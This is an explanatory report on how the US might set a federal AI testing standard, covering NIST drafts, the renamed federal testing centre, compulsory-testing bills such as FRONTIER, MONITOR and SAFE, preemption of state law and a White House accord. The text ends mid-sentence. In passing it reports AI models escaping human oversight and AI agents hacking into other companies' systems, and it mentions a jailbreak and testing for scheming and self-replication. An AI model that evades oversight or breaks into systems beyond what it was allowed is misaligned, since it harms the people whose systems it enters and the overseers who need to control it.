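# A federal AI testing standard: whether voluntary evaluation can support one, and what testing standards have achieved so far

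## What is an AI testing standard, and how can a voluntary one become law?

An AI testing standard is a written, shared specification for testing an AI system, reporting on the test or judging the result. Its main use is to make results comparable. Two laboratories that test the same model under the same standard should get similar results, and an outsider should be able to understand what those results mean. Circular A-119, the federal government's general policy on standards, issued by the White House budget office (OMB, 2016), counts test methods, sampling procedures, definitions of terms and management practices as standards, but not codes of ethics.

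No federal statute requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to test those models for dangerous abilities. They test in-house and under government agreements that they are free to leave. Several bills before Congress would make part of that testing mandatory.

"Voluntary" means different things for evaluations and standards. A voluntary evaluation is a test that a developer agrees to without a legal duty, and may decline or end. A voluntary standard is a document that nobody has to follow until a law, regulation or contract requires it. A developer can agree to an evaluation that follows no standard, and a statute can require testing but let the developer choose the method.

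### What a standard can fix

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help someone break into computer networks. A standard for testing this could set the method, the passing score, the process around the test, the contents of the report, or some combination of these. The table uses invented clauses to show how much the choice matters.

| What the standard fixes | A possible clause | What stays open if it fixes nothing else |
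|---|---|---|
| Method | The model attacks a specified simulated company network, with specified software tools and its safeguards off, in 20 attempts | Whether any result is bad enough to matter |
| Passing score | The model fails if it takes over a network in more than one attempt in 20 | How hard the network is, and how much help the tester gives the model |
| Process | The developer runs a cyberattack test before release and after each major update, and a named executive signs off | Which test the developer runs, and what result would stop a release |
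| Reporting | The developer sends the regulator the score, the number of attempts and the model version within 30 days | Whether the test was any good |

A passing score means little unless the test method is specified. A model that looks harmless with one attempt, no tools and its safeguards on may not look harmless with 20 attempts and no safeguards. A law that specified only the score would let the developer choose the easier conditions. Process rules have a different weakness, because a company can meet every deadline and still run a poor test.

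Recent federal drafts deal mostly with how to test models and report the results. They come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guideline, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and the draft sets no threshold that models must meet.

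A newer draft, SP 2400-801, covers "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. Uplift in cyberattacks is separate from a model's ability to break in alone, and a model could do badly on a test of one and well on a test of the other. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents a third draft, AI 200-2, as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Two organisations could both follow such a method faithfully and still get scores that can't be compared.

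Technical bodies tend not to set passing scores because a passing score is a decision about how much risk the public should bear, and OMB's Circular leaves "the level of acceptable risk" to the agencies that Congress has put in charge of a subject. OMB does encourage those agencies to take test methods, sampling procedures and protocols from consensus standards. It also expects mainly empirical methods of measurement and testing to need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. A method for testing cyberattack skills might therefore move from a voluntary standard into a regulation with little argument, but a passing score probably would not.

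### Who tests, and who vouches for the tester

An evaluation measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In the cyberattack example, the result might be three break-ins in 20 attempts. An audit checks a developer's practices, records and claims against stated criteria. The auditor may rerun the test, or may only read the logs to check that there were 20 attempts and that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. Certification is a written statement that a product or company meets a standard, so it is possible only if the standard sets requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing body is competent and independent enough for the work. OMB groups testing, certification and accreditation under "conformity assessment", along with the supplier's declaration, in which a maker vouches for its own product. The Circular states no general preference among them.

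Different parties can also run the same evaluation. In self-testing, the developer tests its own model, with the fullest access and an obvious interest in the result. In third-party testing, an outside organisation runs the tests. One example is METR, a nonprofit research group in California that studies how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. In government testing, public employees do the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models and has run joint tests with its American counterpart, a small centre inside NIST.

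That American centre has had three names. The Commerce Department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a community wiki page. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would focus more on the potential of commercial systems while continuing to evaluate their safety. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This name follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, links the campaign to a presidential action of September 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials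 to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October. In the centre's recent documents, "SI systems" means AI systems.

The centre's tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards and evaluating models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements that provide for tests before release. The centre cannot compel a company to take part, and its staff now report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

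### From a voluntary document to a binding rule

In most American industries, binding standards start as technical standards written by committees at private organizations. One of the oldest of these organizations, ASTM International, dates from 1898 and describes its standards as "strictly voluntary". Federal staff still help write them. In 2016, ASTM counted more than 1,400 people from federal agencies taking part in its technical committees.

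OMB requires a voluntary consensus standard to come from a process that has openness, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal, and consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Balance means that no single interest dominates the decisions, so test rules that frontier developers drew up among themselves would probably not qualify, even if the rules were good.

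Federal law then steers agencies towards documents that do qualify. Section 12(d) of the 1995 Act, as reproduced in NIST's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this where compliance would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", if its head sends OMB an explanation. Circular A-119 defines "impractical" broadly, to include using any standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient for the agency's purpose, or less useful than another.

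Agencies do not often report using the government's own standards in place of voluntary consensus standards. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counted 83 such government standards in use in fiscal year 2024, excluding the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. The count is low partly because agencies need not report using a government standard when no similar consensus standard exists.

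Much of AI testing may lack a suitable consensus standard. A January 2026 report published by NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need AI standards. When no suitable standard exists, the Circular lets an agency write its own, ask a standards body to produce one, or use a suitable document from elsewhere. A regulator could therefore adopt CAISI's guidelines or a practice that developers already share, but the 1995 Act would not push it to do so.

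The Act also doesn't give any agency power over a new subject. It governs which standard an agency picks once another statute has let it make rules. Frontier AI has no such statute, and the bills in Congress would supply one in different ways. An agency with that power can bind companies to a standard by citing it in a rule, or it can accept compliance with the standard as proof that a company has met a broader duty.

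An agency can make a voluntary standard binding through **incorporation by reference**, which means writing a regulation that cites the standard instead of copying it out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2015), the law treats the cited text as published once the Director of the Federal Register approves, provided that the text is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. An older government explainer, also titled *Incorporation by Reference*, states that the material has "the force and effect of law". OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, adopted the National Electrical Code this way.

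A rule on button batteries, which small children can swallow, shows how a statute, a private standard and government-written requirements can work together. Congress called for safety requirements in a statute, Reese's Law. For products that contain the batteries, the Consumer Product Safety Commission incorporated UL 4200A, a private standard with performance and labelling requirements. For the labels on battery packaging, the Commission's staff reviewed 14 American, international and Australian documents and found that none of them alone met the statute's requirements. The Commission therefore wrote that part itself, borrowing from several of them, and Reczek lists it among the year's new government standards. In an older case, on bunk beds, the Commission went beyond an ASTM standard because it wanted more protection against children becoming trapped.

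Two features of the mechanism would matter for AI. The first is that the text must be available. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. An agency would have trouble incorporating a test that the affected companies cannot read, although a statute could require them to submit their models to a government tester who keeps the test's contents secret.

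The other is speed. OMB asks agencies to review the standards they have incorporated every three to five years, or sooner for urgent reasons. Adopting a new edition takes a new rule, which can be quick if nobody objects. The Chinese company Z.ai released two successive models about two months apart in the summer of 2026, according to NIST. A regulation that cited one fixed set of cyberattack tasks could be several model generations behind before its first scheduled review.

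Under a **presumption of compliance**, the law states a duty in general terms, and the regulator presumes that anyone who follows a named standard has met it, unless someone shows otherwise. For example, a statute might require "reasonable testing for cyberattack risk". A developer that ran the standard 20-attempt test would be presumed to have complied, while one that preferred another method could use it but would have to show that it was good enough.

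The guide *U.S. Standards System*, on the StandardsPortal website, describes a similar American arrangement, in which an agency accepts a standard as one way to comply without making it compulsory. It contrasts this with a guideline, where the agency may still find a violation even if a firm follows the guideline exactly. Companies have good reason to like a presumption of compliance, since it tells them in advance what will satisfy the regulator. It also makes the work of the committee that writes the standard more consequential, because a weak standard would protect the companies that follow it.

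**Procurement.** The government can also require companies that sell to it to meet a standard. This affects only companies that want federal business, but it does not need an industry-wide regulation. CAISI has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to support AI evaluation at the purchasing stage.

A voluntary software security guideline, NIST's SP 800-218, became a condition of sale to federal agencies in September 2022, when OMB told agencies to obtain a producer's own statement that it complied with the guideline before using its software. OMB has since rescinded the mandate, as Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* recounts. OMB did not need a vote in Congress to do this because it had set the requirement by memorandum, and an AI testing condition set the same way would be just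 as easy to withdraw.

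## What would the bills before Congress require, and who objects?

Congress is considering two kinds of AI testing bill. Some would keep testing voluntary and strengthen the government's ability to do it. Others would make testing mandatory for developers of the most capable models, but differ on who would do the testing and whether a bad result would stop a release. None had become law by 6 December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

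### Bills that keep testing voluntary

The Senate has the Future of AI Innovation Act (S.3952) and the TEST AI Act (S.1633), and the House has a bill to write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law. A developer could still decline a test under any of the three bills.

The House bill would mainly make the centre harder to close, by giving it its own statute. The Commerce Department set it up without a vote in Congress, and a future secretary could close it the same way. Being more secure might help the centre keep staff and plan ahead.

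### Bills that make testing compulsory

The oldest of the bills that would make testing compulsory is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), written by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The 2025 bill would put a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit systems above a set threshold of computing power before releasing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. ObjectSecurity, a security company, says the programme would include standardised tests, some of them classified, and "red-team" exercises, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. A developer that ignored the programme could not deploy its model and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

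Under this bill, standards would come after testing. Its text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, calls for a plan that uses the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The tests would cover, among other things, a model's potential as a weapon, its ability to copy itself and its capacity for scheming. Testing first makes sense if nobody yet knows what a dangerous score looks like. Developers would therefore have to take part in the tests at first, but would not have to pass them.

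**From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER.** The best-known House bill began as part of a much larger draft. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Besides frontier safety, its provisions included a study of content moderation, a voluntary federal testing programme and disclosure of mass layoffs linked to AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

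The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, who include the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

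Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan and four other members as cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The new bill kept the draft's core provisions on frontier models, narrowed its effect on state law and tightened the auditing and reporting rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

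**How FRONTIER works.** The July bill covers any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations. It then sorts these companies by size, using figures for the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and reports critical safety incidents to the government.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending also publishes a safety framework and undergoes an independent audit each year.
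- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, for continuous assessment.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's safety framework would set the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company would assess its models against them and decide whether to deploy. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for these frameworks. The annual audit would check whether the company followed its framework, so a company with undemanding thresholds could pass the audit easily unless the Under Secretary's rules prevented it.

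The verification organisation must make a broader judgement about whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

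This sets the passing standard in words, without a numerical score. Two competent verifiers could disagree about whether a model passes, even with the same cyberattack results, because one expected the model to speed up medical research and the other didn't. They might not even have the same results, because each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Federal rules would set minimum requirements for the assessments, but unless those rules were quite specific, FRONTIER would license testers without giving them a common test.

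It does give verifiers a reason to be careful, because a verifier can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation. A verifier can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

The July text would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, yet such improvements let developers build a given capability with less computing power. A dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would stay outside the law until Congress changed it.

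Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill lets states go further than federal law and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

**MONITOR and SAFE.** Two stricter proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote that legislation was needed to require them at all companies. He announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, describes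 the act as a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and Beyer said then that they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

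SAFE also covers the pace of AI development, as well as individual models. Hashim and colleagues explain that the Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other federal bill had proposed this.

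The table compares the four compulsory bills. Dashes mark details that the cited accounts leave out.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal | FRONTIER (July text) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above a computing threshold | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who tests | Department of Energy | The developer and third parties; licensed private verifiers assess the top tier | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
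| What is tested | Dangers such as use as a weapon, self-replication and loss of control | Catastrophic risk, and the developer's measures against it | Advanced models, before release | Models, before internal use and before release |
| Pass mark | None at first; the programme would recommend standards | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; no score | Government approval | Safety standards set by government |
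| Who can block a release | The statute bars release if the developer does not comply | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Government, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order | – | Civil penalties, plus liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
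| Start date | – | Main rules due in 180 days; frameworks and audits in a year | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
| State law | – | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports; the November revision does not override stronger state laws | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

The fines would take a much larger share of some companies' revenue than others'. A developer that only just reached FRONTIER's top tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, could owe $365 million for one violation that lasted a year, more than a fifth of its average annual revenue. A company with ten times the revenue could owe the same amount.

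### One release under three bills

Suppose a developer in FRONTIER's top tier has finished training a model. In the developer's own tests, the model broke into a simulated company network in three of 20 attempts. The developer thinks its safeguards will stop customers from using this ability, and it wants to release the model next month. Suppose also that all the duties in each bill are already in force.

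*Under FRONTIER*, in its July version, the company compares the result with the threshold in its own framework and decides to release the model. It publishes a transparency report on the model's capabilities and risks, but may remove sensitive details. Its verifier can see the full records at any time. If the verifier thinks the safeguards are weak, it can recommend corrections, and federal rules might require the company to make them. But the company does not need the verifier's approval to release the model.

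If the verifier decides that the risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and usually comes after notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. The company can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

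The main difficulty is the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". Three successful break-ins on a simulated network show that a model has a capability, but not that anyone is about to use it to cause $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary could find it hard to defend an order based on the test result alone. The same section would be the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

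*Under MONITOR*, the company needs approval before it can release the model next month. An independent verification organisation tests the model, and the government can refuse permission. Under FRONTIER, the company can release the model unless the government acts to stop it and gives its reasons. Delay by the regulator therefore hurts the company under MONITOR, but leaves the public exposed under FRONTIER.

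*Under SAFE*, government evaluators test the model earlier, before the company's own staff begin using it. A model that can break into networks may be dangerous inside the company too. The government's standard determines whether three break-ins in 20 attempts is a failure. If the model fails, the Commerce Secretary can block its release. If it passes and later attacks another firm's systems unprompted, the developer is liable for the damage.

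If the company released its model six months after the law passed, FRONTIER's main rules would only just be due, and the first frameworks and audits would be another six months away. Under SAFE, the Secretary could already issue an emergency order, but most of the other measures would be a year away. Hashim and colleagues call this delay SAFE's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Some delay may be unavoidable, since a standard the government wrote in a few weeks might be too poor to justify blocking anything.

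### The fight over state law

The most bitter dispute has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. FRONTIER's July text would have barred states from imposing their own duties on developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it had in mind. States would have kept their general laws, protections for children and power to regulate how people and businesses use AI.

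The draft's proponents favor preemption because they think consistent national standards support innovation better than a growing patchwork of state laws, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Preemption could also prevent inconsistent test results, since one model could receive three different scores if three states used different cyberattack tests.

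The cost of complying with different state rules is a weaker argument here than it would be for most industries. FRONTIER's audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and those companies can afford lawyers in several states. Conflicting test methods would be a nuisance even for them, but Congress could address that more narrowly by requiring states to accept federal test results while leaving them free to ask for more.

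Opponents mainly worry that Congress will replace working laws with weaker ones, or with nothing for a while. Trahan's office reported that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised FRONTIER in July but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Under the July timetable, if preemption took effect when the bill became law, states could be unable to enforce their rules on frameworks for a year before developers had to publish the frameworks required by federal law.

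The scope of preemption mattered a lot to people who wanted federal legislation, such as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. In July, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law (*Congress Should Do Something*). After Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption provision, he called FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted changes.

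Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that many Democrats saw FRONTIER as a nonstarter because of its preemption clause, and that Beyer and Jacobs both disliked it for that reason. Party leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate draft from Senate negotiators would also have overridden state AI laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models.

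By 4 December the clause had disappeared from the leading proposals. The revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Dropping the clause may have lost votes. Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, had said in October that there would be "no compromise or effective national AI governance framework" unless Senator Maria Cantwell got serious about preemption. Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER fits Thierer's prediction, although Trahan says the two are still talking. SAFE is some evidence against the prediction, since its one Republican sponsor, Maloy, praised the bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

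### Who should set the standard?

A coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

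SAFE comes closest to what they asked for. The revised FRONTIER satisfies them on state law, but Hashim and colleagues note that it still has no binding federal safety standards.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sided with the coalition on this question in a framework she published on 7 October, which is a set of principles rather than a bill. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. These would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and agents that escape secure test environments, with separate standards for open-source models. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

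Under Cantwell's framework, NIST's scientists or another agency would have to decide how many break-ins are too many. This would be new work for NIST, whose draft guideline on benchmarks sets no passing score.

The practical objection to any such standard is that it will become outdated. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification, told Trahan's office that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers competing verifiers who can change their methods as models change. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes FRONTIER for a related reason: it focuses on a handful of companies and doesn't micromanage how they build models.

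Cantwell would keep the standards current by updating them regularly, and Jacobs says that SAFE is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Both would be difficult, because changing a federal regulation normally takes months and invites lawsuits. But the objection that standards will go out of date applies much more to some kinds than to others. A fixed list of cyberattack tasks would date quickly. A standard would last longer if it required developers to let government testers try the best available attacks, and required that the model not take over a well-defended network.

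Free-market groups have broader concerns. Cato, a libertarian think tank, named the Great American AI Act's implications for free expression as a subject for closer study. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. The White House's view matters more than any think tank's because a bill needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

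Industry is divided, and some developers want a law. Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". In October it emerged that one of them, Anthropic, had written a draft bill and taken it to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or to cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

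Those figures are almost the same as FRONTIER's, and both bills require the danger to be imminent. The bills differ more over the testers. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluate could pay them. FRONTIER's verifiers would need a licence, which the Under Secretary could grant only after finding that they are independent of the industry and that their methods are adequate. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than FRONTIER. He argued that it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is today.

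### Is an imperfect federal law better than none?

Several people who saw flaws in FRONTIER still wanted Congress to pass something like it. In comments that Trahan's office published, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called it "actually worth going for". He thought federal third-party evaluation would quickly build expertise that does not depend on the executive branch scrambling to respond to each crisis. It would also show outsiders how AI companies use their models internally, which testing the released product cannot do. On this view, a regulator with weak powers could start learning now, and Congress could strengthen it later.

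Hashim, discussing Anthropic's draft, replies that Congress may not revisit the issue. He argues that political interest in AI safety is unusually high, and that a weak law could exhaust it and prevent stronger regulation even as the risks grow. Schiff says Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. That example can support either side, because it shows the harm of waiting for a better bill and also how rarely Congress legislates on technology.

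The risk of passing an imperfect law depends largely on what it would take away. The July version of FRONTIER would have removed state rules and narrowed the federal government's other options for restricting a model, so a badly run federal programme could have left the public with less protection than before. A law that lets states go further carries much less of that risk, because California could still enforce its own law if the federal tests were poor. The case for accepting a flawed bill is therefore stronger for the November and December proposals than for the Great American AI Act, although Hashim's worry about lost momentum applies to all of them.

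No bill with compulsory requirements was close to passing in early December. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill by mid-September. In October, Hashim and Irwin wrote that a reported bill from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was apparently far from a deal. They expected none of the proposals then in circulation to pass in 2026.

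Democrats take control of both houses in January, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee. They will still need Republican votes, and so far only one Republican, Maloy, has sponsored or cosponsored any of the three newest bills.

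## How does the federal government test AI models without a statute?

The federal government tests AI models, or has others check them, under three arrangements. Developers have testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre, a White House framework provides early access to the most capable models, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. None is based on an AI statute. The government can also compel companies through export controls, and critics argue that its use of them in June 2026 made the three arrangements hard to refuse.

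### From testing agreements to an executive order

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part in voluntary pre-release testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The centre got a new name and a more commercial mission in 2025 but no new powers, so it still needed developers' consent to test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the voluntary testing in 2026.

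The White House became more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same deadline to create a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models.

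The access would last up to 30 days, down from the 90 days officials had considered, according to Mondaq. It would come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so a public release might be later still.

The order defines covered models only by their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although the centre could still test it under its own agreements. The order also gives the centre only a small formal role. NIST's director is one of several officials the agencies must consult, and the NSA makes the decision.

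### The June withdrawal and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. It probably had little choice, since a company that cannot check each user's nationality can comply only by switching the model off. The models returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare.

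The government was partly concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a disagreement over whether adversaries could exploit it. The administration had not yet put its order into effect, so Anthropic had no agreed threshold to meet.

OpenAI followed on 26 June, releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it did not want government vetting of early users to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

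The government finished its framework at the end of July, and has not published it.

### The accord and its deadlines

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, did not sign.

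The accord has four voluntary steps. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also said they would try to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

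Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing".

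On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to oversee AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Force's job includes implementing the accord, and Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Such an organisation could write a shared testing standard, but a document written under frontier developers' control would probably not qualify as a consensus standard.

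The Force began by telling AI companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the White House published the first dates for carrying out the accord, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

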